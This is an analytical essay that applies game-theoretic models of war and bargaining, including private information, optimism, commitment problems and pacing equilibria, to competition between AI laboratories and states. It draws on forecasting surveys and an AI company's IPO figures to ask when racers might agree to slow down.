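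Smith and Stam conclude that rivals are less likely to go to war over a later dispute if their last war was long than if it was short. If they do fight again, the longer and costlier the last war was, the shorter the new one should be. By this logic, laboratories that have competed through many generations of models should find it easier to agree on their relative strength than newcomers would.

Slantchev criticises the model because the sides learn only from battles and ignore what offers and refusals reveal. Fey and Ramsay make the more basic objection that explaining war by differing priors leaves the disagreement itself unexplained, which they think is close to saying that nations fight because they like to. They argue that if the beliefs differ because of education, culture or experience, a theorist should model these as differences in information.

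They also show that rivals with a common prior can learn the same fact and disagree more as a result. Suppose A and B each consider three possibilities equally likely, and A would win in only one of each three. Both put A's chance of winning at one third, but their sets of possibilities differ. They then learn that a possibility in which A loses is false. It was among B's three, so B now puts A's chance at one half. A had already ruled it out and stays at one third. In the AI race, a test result might likewise change one laboratory's estimate but not that of another laboratory that already knew the result.

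But Fey and Ramsay accept that rational people with a common prior must agree once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Disagreement that persists after people share their estimates is therefore a rough sign of differing priors. AI researchers publish widely different estimates of the danger and keep disagreeing after reading one another's arguments. Unless they are reasoning badly or misreporting their views, private information alone is a poor explanation for their disagreement.

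Smith and Stam (2006) reply in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* that their approach helps explain how rational actors who disagree can still settle during a war. Fey and Ramsay are right to ask where the disagreement comes from. For AI, part of the answer may be that nobody has lived through the development of systems more capable than people. Yildiz argues that a common prior is a good approximation for people who share a very long past, and nobody has such a past with these systems.

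### Waiting to persuade

Yildiz gives a different reason why optimistic rivals might wait. Two people are dividing a dollar, and chance decides who makes an offer in each round. The one who makes more offers will get more of the dollar, so the chance of making an offer represents bargaining power. Both see who makes each offer, and neither has private information. But each expects to be chosen more often than the other expects them to be.

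Each racer expects the coming evidence to prove it right and the other to give in. If beliefs respond quickly to evidence, both prefer to wait, even though a deal today could leave each better off by its own estimate.

Yildiz measures the disagreement $y_t$ by how far the two estimates add up to more than 1. With the learning rule from the last example, after $t$ rounds it is

$$y_t = \frac{\Delta}{n+t}$$

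The number $n$ measures how firm the beliefs are, and $\Delta$ how far apart they started. If each starts as though it had seen ten rounds and been chosen in seven of them, then $n = 10$, $\Delta = 4$ and the initial disagreement is 0.4. The parties will certainly settle by the time one more round would reduce their disagreement by no more than

$$\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the fraction of the dollar's value that remains after a round of delay.

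If each round of delay destroys 1 percent of the value, the two sides in the model refuse seven offers and then settle, whatever happens in those rounds. The delay loses them about 7 percent of the dollar. Their estimates still add up to 1.24 when they settle, so they remain far from agreeing. Their disagreement would take almost 400 rounds to become negligible by Yildiz's definition. They settle much earlier because each has learned enough that it is no longer easy to persuade.

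The two sides take longer to agree when they are more patient. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by only 0.1 percent, they refuse at least 50 offers. They would agree sooner if their initial beliefs were firmer. If each had started as though it had seen 100 rounds and been chosen in 70 of them, they would disagree just as much at first but settle immediately, because neither could hope to change the other's mind soon. In an earlier paper, Yildiz proved more generally that parties who will remain optimistic for long enough agree at once.

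In a version with continuous time, the longest possible delay is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,y_0}{r}} - p$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $y_0$ is the initial disagreement, $r$ the rate at which the parties discount the future, and $p$ the time in which their disagreement halves. With an initial disagreement of 0.4 and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, they might wait for up to a year if the disagreement halves in a year. If it takes four years or more to halve, they settle at once. Very fast learning also leaves little delay, because the evidence soon arrives.

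In models of private information, delay is possible but not certain, because a weak rival might accept the first offer. In Yildiz's model, both sides know from the start that they will wait and for how long. The remedies also differ, because an inspector who revealed the rivals' secrets would not help in Yildiz's model, where both sides already have the same information.

Yildiz's model is about bargaining power, but he says its insights extend to optimism about the value of a deal, the parties' alternatives or the cost of delay. That could include disputes about how dangerous AI is. Suppose a company that wants strict limits expects the next generation of models to behave dangerously, while its competitor expects them to be safe. The first company rejects a weak limit because it thinks the competitor will soon accept a strict one, and the competitor rejects any strict limit because it expects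 the first company to stop worrying. A steady flow of striking new results would give both a reason to keep waiting. Unlike in Yildiz's model, the evidence that persuades them might be the disaster that the limits were meant to prevent.

A deadline can have a similar effect. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2011), a review of this research, reports that optimistic parties put off agreement until just before a nearby deadline. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz 2014) finds a comparable delay before elections. If governments expected a single evaluation or an upcoming election to improve their bargaining position, they might refuse to compromise until it was over. More frequent and less decisive evaluations might make them less inclined to wait.

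### When a rival's persistence is good news

Companies in a research race also learn about the technology by watching whether their competitors stay in. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models two firms seeking an invention that only one can win. Each starts with some private evidence about whether the project is promising and pays a steady cost to continue. It then sees only whether anyone has succeeded and whether the other firm is still competing. The longer neither succeeds, the more pessimistic both become. A firm should quit when its expected chance of success per year, multiplied by the value of the prize, falls below the yearly cost.

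Suppose the prize is worth 100 and research costs 5 a year, so a firm should continue only if it sees at least a 5 percent chance of success each year. Firm A's own evidence suggests a 4 percent chance. But firm B is still spending money and may know something encouraging, so A raises its estimate to 6 percent and stays. B may be staying partly because A is. When B quits, A infers how weak B's evidence was, lowers its estimate and leaves at once, wishing it had left earlier.

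Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. If all the evidence had been public, firms with different costs would normally have quit at different times. They also describe a quitter's curse, in which a firm leaves, sees that its better-informed rival has stayed, and realises it left too soon. An earlier version of their paper, *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (2007), finds that pessimistic firms may leave so early that there is too little research overall.

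In the 1980s, programmes in Japan, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe all pursued massively parallel hardware for "fifth generation" computers. They all gave it up around the early 1990s, after the few machines they had built failed commercially. The timing is consistent with a survivor's curse, but the commercial failures were public, so the teams may simply have reacted to the same bad news.

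In Powell's model, an enemy that survives another battle looks stronger, so its opponent becomes more willing to concede. In this research race, when a competitor keeps going, the prize looks easier to win, which gives the other firm a reason to continue. A laggard that sees the leader spend another 100 billion dollars on computing might therefore conclude that very capable AI is close and spend more itself.

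Laboratories could also judge the technology's safety by what their rivals do. If each takes the others' willingness to continue as a sign that they have found no serious danger, all of them may be reassured by very little evidence. A laboratory that stopped could then alarm the others more than its published results had, provided they believed it stopped because of something it had learned and not because it was short of money.

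Failures are especially hard to observe. *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation* (Akcigit and Liu, 2011) argues that firms hide their dead ends because they benefit when competitors waste effort on them. Outsiders who see the successful models but not the abandoned projects may think the technology is easier to develop than it is. Laboratories have less reason to hide a failed safety method if an accident at a competitor would harm them too, but publishing it might still reveal how their systems work.

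### Whether forecasters come to agree

If disputes about AI come mainly from private information, people's views should move much closer together once they share everything they know. The Forecasting Research Institute tested something like this in April and May 2023 with 11 AI experts who were concerned about the technology and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. In the results it published in 2024, the concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

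The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that different information did not explain the groups' disagreement, because if it had, so much exposure to new information and opposing views would have changed their minds more. The journal article about the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

The result fits differing priors better than private information, but the evidence is limited because there were only 22 participants and the institute chose people who strongly disagreed. The participants also mostly exchanged arguments, whereas in the models of Smith and Stam and of Yildiz, beliefs converge because events show who was right. Few events during the two months could have settled a question about 2100.

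The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares a larger panel's forecasts from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average forecasts changed as follows.

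| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, but the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Among the experts and superforecasters, 74 percent stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15 percent raised it by more than a point, and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point.

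Specific predictions can bring faster feedback. The panel's experts and superforecasters expected the longest software task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. This was strong evidence that short-term progress was faster than forecast, though it wasn't direct evidence about whether alignment would be hard.

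Disagreement about the longer term remains wide. The panel's median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Both groups used a demanding definition that required AI to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

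The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its scenario of very rapid progress, expects milestones much earlier than the panel does. In its second update of 2026, the group reported that three separate methods gave similar dates and that its forecasts had become slightly earlier. One of its forecasters gave a 60 percent chance that AI would be able to replace human programmers at a leading AI company by January 2030, and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. This is an easier milestone than the panel's, and the group assumes that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so the dates are not directly comparable. Even if both the group and the panel move their forecasts earlier, they will not come to agree unless the panel moves its forecasts further.

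Forecasters seem to learn from events, but slowly and unevenly. If governments and laboratories are as hard to persuade, Yildiz's model suggests that they should settle now rather than wait for each other to change their minds. They might still keep racing if they overestimate how persuasive the next result will be, or if their disagreement about the technology was never the main obstacle to a settlement.

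## Whether continuing the race costs the racers anything

Rivals who agree on the odds can bargain only over the losses that a settlement would spare them. In the earlier example, the stronger leader and the laggard would each lose 0.02 by racing to the end, so the bargaining range was only 0.04 wide once the laggard was fully informed. If both gained from racing instead, they would have no reason to stop, even if they agreed exactly on who was ahead.

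The relevant cost of racing is the difference between what a laboratory earns by racing and what it would earn by settling. Racing is therefore costly even for a profitable laboratory if it would earn more under a joint limit.

### What the race costs in money

The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 for its first public sale of shares gave an unusually detailed view of a frontier laboratory's finances. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the filing as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

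| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.4 | 4.6 | 16.3 |
| Operating loss | 3.0 | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| Net loss | 8.3 | 42.0 | 80.7 |

Of Anthropic's latest net loss, 72.4 billion dollars is an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic had borrowed from investors who could take shares instead of repayment, and this debt became more valuable as the company did. The operating loss is a better guide to what the business costs to run, and it fell from 184 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 4 percent a year later. Computing, the largest expense, cost 8.9 billion dollars in the latest half-year. Over the same period, the company took in 3.9 billion dollars more than it paid out, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

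Future bills are harder to estimate. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, described a thriving business with a "$441 billion asterisk" for its commitments, while Mowshowitz put the commitments for computing at roughly $800 billion. The two figures presumably cover different contracts. Either sum is many times the company's yearly revenue and may make slowing down expensive. An army that stops fighting saves the cost of the next battle, but a laboratory that slows down still owes money for the chips it has agreed to rent. It could, however, use those chips to serve customers or study safety.

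Fast-growing revenue does not prove that the industry gains from racing. Some of it comes from new customers who will pay for better models, and some from customers who would otherwise have paid a competitor. Only the first kind is a gain for the laboratories as a group. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, and that it will not slow down unilaterally. Both claims are about what a laboratory would lose by stopping alone, which may be a great deal even if the laboratories would all benefit from stopping together.

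Some leaders of AI companies say it would be better if they all stopped. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these answers as a sign that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals did. The answers committed neither man to anything, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would accept.

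### When both racers gain by continuing

Suppose racing to the end adds 0.02 to each side's payoff instead of subtracting 0.02. Racing is now worth 0.80 + 0.02 = 0.82 to the stronger leader, so it will concede at most 0.18. A laggard that knows it faces the stronger leader expects 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 from racing and demands at least that much. Together they want 1.04 from a prize worth 1. Another strong release cannot help them reach a deal, because the laggard already knows how strong the leader is.

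Learning about a rival can even prevent a deal. If the leader is the weaker type, it values racing at 0.62 and will concede up to 0.38. A laggard that thinks the two types equally likely would accept 0.32, so they could settle. Once it learns that the leader is weak, it demands 0.42, which is more than the leader will concede. When no deal would give both sides as much as racing, they will settle only if at least one of them is mistaken about what racing is worth.

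A danger that both believe in can restore the bargaining range. Let $h$ be the chance that racing ends in a disaster that destroys the prize, though not the 0.02 that each side earns along the way, and suppose that a deal would remove the danger. The two values of racing then add up to

$$[0.8(1-h) + 0.02] + [0.2(1-h) + 0.02] = 1.04 - h$$

The total falls to 1 when $h$ reaches 4 percent.

| Chance of disaster | Most the stronger leader will concede | Least the informed laggard will accept |
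|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 4% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.18 |

A deal that would reduce the danger without eliminating it has to reduce it by at least four percentage points. Most of the effect comes from the leader, because it has more to lose. A leader that put the danger at 5 percent would concede enough for a deal even if the laggard dismissed the danger altogether, while the laggard would have to put it at 20 percent if the leader dismissed it.

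*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe were 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates would be enough in this example, but the example's gain of 0.02 is arbitrary, and the surveys do not measure how much a slowdown would reduce the danger.

### Who would bear a disaster

A company can lose only what it has, but a catastrophe might harm billions of people who own no part of the company. Suppose a disaster has a 3 percent chance of happening and would do outsiders ten times as much harm as the prize is worth. The expected harm to outsiders is then 0.30 of the prize's value. The racers count only their own expected loss of 0.03, which is less than the 0.04 they gain together, so they keep racing.

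Anthropic warns in its prospectus of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity from its models, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Khaama Press' *Anthropic IPO*. But warning investors does not make the company liable for the full harm, and only the company's own expected loss affects the bargain.

States stand to lose more, because their citizens are among the victims. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose to pause or race to superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they race. They let the harm from losing control, $C$, exceed the value of a safe victory, which they set at 1.

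In a simplified version of their model, two equal states each have an even chance of winning everything if both pause, and a state that races alone wins unless disaster strikes. Pausing together is worth 0.5 to each state, and racing alone is worth $0.85 - 0.15C$. A state that expects its rival to pause should therefore pause too if $C$ is above about 2.3.

Roussel and colleagues find that in some cases the leading state prefers to pause because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because safety work would use up its only chance of catching up. This makes the laggard harder to satisfy, even though a catastrophe would harm both equally.

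In Fearon's model, higher stakes narrow the bargaining range because the costs of war become smaller relative to the prize. *The Manhattan Trap* gives a reason to expect the costs of a race to superintelligence to rise with the value of winning. A system able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. It would also give whoever controlled it enormous power at home and give rival states a motive to attack the data centres before it was finished. If the paper is right, the bargaining range need not shrink as the stakes rise. These costs would affect bargaining only if governments believed in them.

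### Gains at a rival's expense

Each laboratory may do better by going faster, even if racing harms the laboratories as a group. Gan separates two reasons for this in a model of three equal laboratories. In the model, the laboratories are crossing what he calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one laboratory would destroy the stakes of all three.

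Each of the three laboratories decides how much of its computing to use for making models more capable. If it speeds up, it reaches the prize sooner and improves its odds against the others. It also adds to the danger, but it bears only a third of the expected loss. Whoever set a single pace for all three would consider the whole loss and ignore the improved odds, since one laboratory can improve its odds only by worsening those of the others.

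The table shows how much each month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before the laboratories will accept the delay, and the outcome they reach.

| Who sets the pace | Hazard reduction required per month of delay | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |
| Each laboratory, if speed did not affect who won | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
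| Each laboratory, if speed helps it win | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |

These results imply that, at Gan's discount rate of 3 percent a year, the laboratories' stakes are worth about 24 percent of their full value if they race and about 79 percent under the common rule. Three laboratories that agreed on these numbers would have a very wide bargaining range.

The numbers are illustrative. Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. With a starting figure of 25 percent, the common rule still cuts the risk to about 4 percent, but the gain is much smaller. The model also leaves out the laboratories' earnings from customers during the race, which are the main reason to think racing might pay. Like the altered example, it leaves out harm to everyone else.

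Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit speed, so each laboratory would gain as much as before by accelerating. Audits might make the race safer, but in the model the laboratories respond to extra safety work by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit.

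### From a single choice to a choice of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early, simple model of competitors trading safety for speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues later built on its setup, in which a team's performance is its capability minus its safety. In the original, any number of teams can compete, and the best performer always wins.

Suppose the maximum capability is 1, no team knows its own capability or its rivals', and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Two teams then choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams considered a rival's victory only half as bad as a disaster, they would choose complete safety.

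Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include spending on the race. The only drawback of racing is the danger, which teams accept because they dislike losing. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it can't slow down in response to a rival that slows down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows that response.

In one model of the AI race, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, where a speed of 0 is a pause and 1 is racing. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, so a year of racing adds one unit.

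Safety research and public institutions advance at a constant speed $g$, between 0 and 1, that neither firm can change. Their progress sets a safety threshold. If the more capable firm moves above the threshold, it creates a hazard of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. At or below the threshold, there is no such hazard. The hazard stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

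Until a disaster, a firm with capability $A_i$ and a rival with capability $A_j$ earns profits at the rate

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

A firm's own progress increases its profits at the rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress reduces them at the rate $\beta$. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both earn more if both advance. Development costs nothing. This is the extreme case of the altered example, because the disaster hazard is the only reason to slow down.

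### When both firms gain by pacing

Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly at the safety threshold, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant $\lambda$. If both race for ever, their profits grow at the rate $\alpha - \beta$, but they discount the future at the rate $r$ and lose everything at the rate $\lambda$. As a multiple of current yearly profit, racing is worth

$$R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}$$

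If both develop at speed $g$, they stay on the threshold and face no danger, but their profits grow more slowly. Pacing is worth

$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}$$

Comparing the two, both firms gain from joint pacing when

$$\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

The left side is the hazard the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the profit growth they give up. Let $r = 0.10$, $\alpha - \beta = 0.04$ and $g = 0.5$, all per year. Pacing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5 years of current profit. Racing is worth $1/(0.06 + \lambda)$, which equals 12.5 when the hazard is 2 percent a year. At 1 percent, racing is worth 14.3 years, so neither firm wants to pace. At 3 percent, it is worth 11.1 years, so both would rather pace.

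This comparison shows whether a better outcome exists for both firms, but not whether they will reach it. To find out, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If $\alpha = 0.08$ and $\beta = 0.04$, the difference is still 0.04, and each firm gives up 2 percentage points of profit growth when both slow from racing to half speed. A firm that slows alone gives up $(1-g)\alpha$, or 4 points, because its rival keeps racing.

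| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Better for both | What firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing | Race |
| Between 2% and 4% | Pacing | Either race or pace |
| Above 4% | Pacing | Pace |

Below 2 percent, pacing cannot last, because a firm that races gets at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does. Between 2 and 4 percent, each firm paces if it expects the other to respond by pacing, and races if it expects the other to race regardless. Above 4 percent, it is no longer credible that both would race in every situation, because a firm that was ahead at the threshold would slow down even if its rival did not.

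The firms in the middle region may still race even though they see each other's capabilities and agree on the danger. More evidence about relative strength would not help them, because they need a way to settle on the better of two possible patterns of behavior. Their problem is therefore closer to miscoordination, which is on Clifton's list, than to the private information problem that Fearon describes.

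In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may slow down or pause until it does. From then on they pace together. The leader gives up its lead in return for safety, as a stronger country might make a concession in a peace treaty, though the firms need not sign anything. If safety is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, because a pause would mean a long wait in danger.

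When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace $\lambda$ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. The cutoffs keep the same form. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because it lets the firms grow faster without danger. If the hazard were constant and $g$ were 0.9, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.4 and 0.8 percent a year.

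All this depends on both firms knowing the hazard. If one estimated it at 1 percent a year and the other at 5 percent, they would disagree about whether pacing benefited them at all, and watching each other's releases might do little to resolve the disagreement. Fudenberg and Koh also count only lost profits, and they note that firms that cared about wider harm would find pacing easier to sustain.

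### When rivals see progress late

Fudenberg and Koh assume a fixed lag $L$ between building a model and releasing it. A new capability earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after this lag. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces therefore builds a lead of $(1-g)L$ before the rival can react, and keeps it even if the rival then races too.

If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot pace, however short the lag is. Between the cutoffs, they can pace only if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 3.5 years at a hazard of 2.5 percent a year and about 8 years at 3 percent. Above the upper cutoff, the firms can pace however long the lag is.

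These limits are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If every rate were ten times as high, the limits would be a tenth as long, so firms facing a hazard of 25 percent a year could tolerate a lag of only about four months. AI revenue grows much faster than the profits in the example, which suggests that delays of a few months, such as Anthropic's with its unreleased models, could matter.

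Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by having an evaluator like METR work inside the company. But Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities increases the risk in some circumstances, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it does so between close rivals. The results differ partly because teams in the latter two models choose their level of safety only once, so seeing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Firms that can change speed at any time may hold back because a rival would see them accelerate and do the same.

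Transparency alone does not guarantee restraint, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, even if the hazard is high. If two firms are level and one keeps racing, the other would lose profits by slowing down and would not make the frontier safer.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. When delays are short, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather confirm that the other has stopped first. When delays are long enough, both may race until disaster, even though each would have stopped if it had known that the other would follow.

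### What a refusal to settle reveals

A costly war can also reveal who is strong. In Powell's model, S learns from a refusal because another battle is riskier for a weak D than for a strong one. The political scientists William Spaniel and Peter Bils stress that delay reveals a rival's type only if it is worse for some types than for others.

Suppose a laboratory can accept a share of 0.30 now or hold out for a year and get 0.35. If a weak laboratory loses 0.08 from a year of racing and a strong one loses 0.02, waiting is worth 0.27 to the weak one and 0.33 to the strong one. The weak laboratory accepts and the strong one refuses, so the other side learns which it is facing. If both lose 0.02, both refuse, and the other side learns nothing. The same happens if both gain 0.02 from the year, because waiting is then worth 0.37 to either.

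A profitable race therefore removes the bargaining range and makes persistence easy for everyone, so continuing reveals very little about a competitor's strength. An offer could still separate strong competitors from weak ones, but only if their profits differ and the offer falls between what each type expects from waiting.

Outside funding weakens the signal in another way. A laboratory that depends on investors can continue as long as they believe in it. If they cannot tell a strong laboratory from a weak one, they will fund both on similar terms, and delay will cost both about the same. The rival then learns what investors believe, which may be based on public test scores the rival has already seen.

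Tighter funding could make a laboratory's decision to keep racing more informative to its rivals. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), doubts about debt-funded spending had led to a worldwide fall in AI and technology shares by late October. More selective investors might demand better evidence, such as audited profits or a look at unreleased models. If weak laboratories then had to pay more for funding, or could not get it, rivals could treat a laboratory's staying in the race as some evidence of its strength.

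### Whether the money could run out

A contest can end through exhaustion as well as agreement. In Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner's model of war, fighting uses up the resources that each side needs to continue. A side that is running out of resources has a growing reason to accept poor terms.

Anthropic does not seem close to that point. It held 131.7 billion dollars in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Financial Express's report on the filing. That would last more than 90 years at the operating loss of early 2026, but it would cover less than a third of 441 billion dollars in commitments and about a sixth of 800 billion. The company will have to get most of the money from future customers or new investors, and it warns in the prospectus that its revenue growth could slow.

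Investors were still willing to provide large sums that autumn, but on less generous terms. Khaleej Times cited a Reuters report that some current and prospective investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion, and SpaceX had arranged a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers. These reported fundraising figures do not establish that the race caused losses.

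Rivals may also help each other stay in the race. Google competes with Anthropic but, as Khaama Press notes, has also invested in it and supplies it with computing power. Such financing is rare between enemies in war. As an investor and supplier, Google stands to gain from Anthropic's success, so it has less reason than a wartime enemy to wait for its rival to run out of money.

The prospectus may itself reduce uncertainty about how long a rival can afford to keep racing. This is normally private information, but a company that lists its shares must publish its accounts regularly, so its competitors no longer have to race against it to learn the state of its finances. They may still disagree about its future revenue, which the accounts don't show.

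A funding squeeze on the whole industry would affect bargaining differently from the failure of one laboratory. If more expensive borrowing turned the gain of 0.02 in the altered example into a cost of 0.02, the stronger leader would again concede up to 0.22 and an informed laggard would again accept 0.18, so they could settle without learning anything new about each other. But if the squeeze made the laggard likely to run out of money first, its chance of winning would also fall, and the leader would offer less. If the laggard did not believe its funding was in danger, they would then keep racing.

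## Whether the racers can stop and stay stopped

A leader and a laggard might agree on the odds, see that racing harms them both, and still not settle because neither expects the other to keep the agreement. This cannot happen in Powell's and Slantchev's models, where every accepted offer is final. But governments can take a concession and attack later, and a laboratory that has promised to stop training can resume soon after.

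### When power is about to shift

Powell dropped the assumption in his 2006 article, arguing that a large and rapid shift of power can make every possible deal fail, even when both sides know everything about each other.

Suppose a declining state and a rising state dispute a territory worth 1 a year for the next two years. A war now would decide who holds it in both years, and each side would lose 0.2 from the fighting. The declining state would win with probability 0.8, so war now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 to it. To avoid war, the rising state can hand over the whole territory this year, which is worth 1, and promise more next year. But by next year the declining state would win with probability only 0.2 and would lose 0.1 from fighting over the one remaining year, so war would then be worth only 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.1 to it. The rising state will have no reason to give it more than that.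 The declining state therefore expects 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 from peace, which is less than the 1.4 it expects from war now, so it attacks.

Both states would have done better if the declining state had received 1.5 over the two years. The rising state would promise this today, but it cannot bind itself to keep the promise once it is strong. A smaller shift would not cause a war. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.6, it could count on 0.5 next year, and peace would be worth 1.5 to it. In this example, it attacks only if it expects its chance to fall below one half.

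As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) point out in *The Armed Peace*, Powell traced several other obstacles to the same source, including first-strike advantages and disputes over things that themselves confer military power. Advanced chips and AI models plainly do. A laggard that gave up its chips, or a leader that shared its best model, would lose some of its ability to resist the next demand.

### How fighting might make peace trustworthy

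By Leventoğlu and Slantchev's count, 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 stopped short of total victory. It is hard to see why a war caused by mistrust would ever end in a settlement. They argue that a theory of war has to explain both how a war starts and how the fighting removes its cause. Theories based on private information can do this, because fighting reveals the information. They think Powell's argument explains only how a war starts.

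Their own model has no private information. In each period, two states negotiate over everything they have, including the disputed prize and their own resources, and then each decides whether to attack. An agreement binds neither of them. A state that attacks an unprepared rival cannot collapse in that battle, but the rival might.

Say the prize and the two states' resources are worth 10 in total, each battle destroys 1, and a surprise attack has a 30 percent chance of finishing off the victim. The attacker would then take the remaining 9, so this chance is worth 2.7 to it. If the victim survives, the two still have 9 between them, and both want to settle at once. Each state therefore expects an attack to bring it 2.7 plus 70 percent of its share in that later settlement. For the two states together, this comes to

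$$2 \times 2.7 + 0.7 \times 9 = 11.7$$

Each side will keep the peace only if its share is at least what it expects to gain by attacking, and the two have only 10 to divide.

Peace would hold if each side could convince the other that a surprise attack would start a long war. If such a war left the two sides with an average of only 5 in total, the sum would fall to 8.9. But once attacked, neither side would want to fight that long, so the threat is not credible. Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that the desire for peace itself weakens deterrence.

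Fighting solves the problem by destroying part of the prize. When only 4 is left, the same calculation gives 3.9, and the states can settle, though by then they may have lost more than the prize was worth. They may also miss this chance. If the prize is large and one side has the resources for only one more battle, the other side expects its opponent to collapse and keeps fighting.

The AI race seems to lack this remedy. Racing uses up money, but it also makes the prize grow (Anthropic's revenue, for example, has grown), so a racer has more to gain from breaking a deal later. The other half of the argument may apply better, since a leader has little reason to settle with a laboratory that is about to run out of money.

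### Whether one racer could become dominant

Delaney thinks AI could produce an extreme shift of power. A country that breaks a treaty today can expect worse trade terms and less military cooperation, which gives it some reason to keep its word. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore those penalties. Its rivals could not rely on any promise it made, so they have a motive to attack before it gains that advantage. In the territory example, the advantage would cut the declining state's chance of winning next year to almost nothing.

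Fearon doubts that the shift would be so large. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AI made one country's economy grow enormously, that country could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

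To escape the threat, a state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same time, despite any decoys, and nobody could test the plan beforehand. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a rival from smuggling in small nuclear devices, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon thinks only something like mass mind control could rule out every such response.

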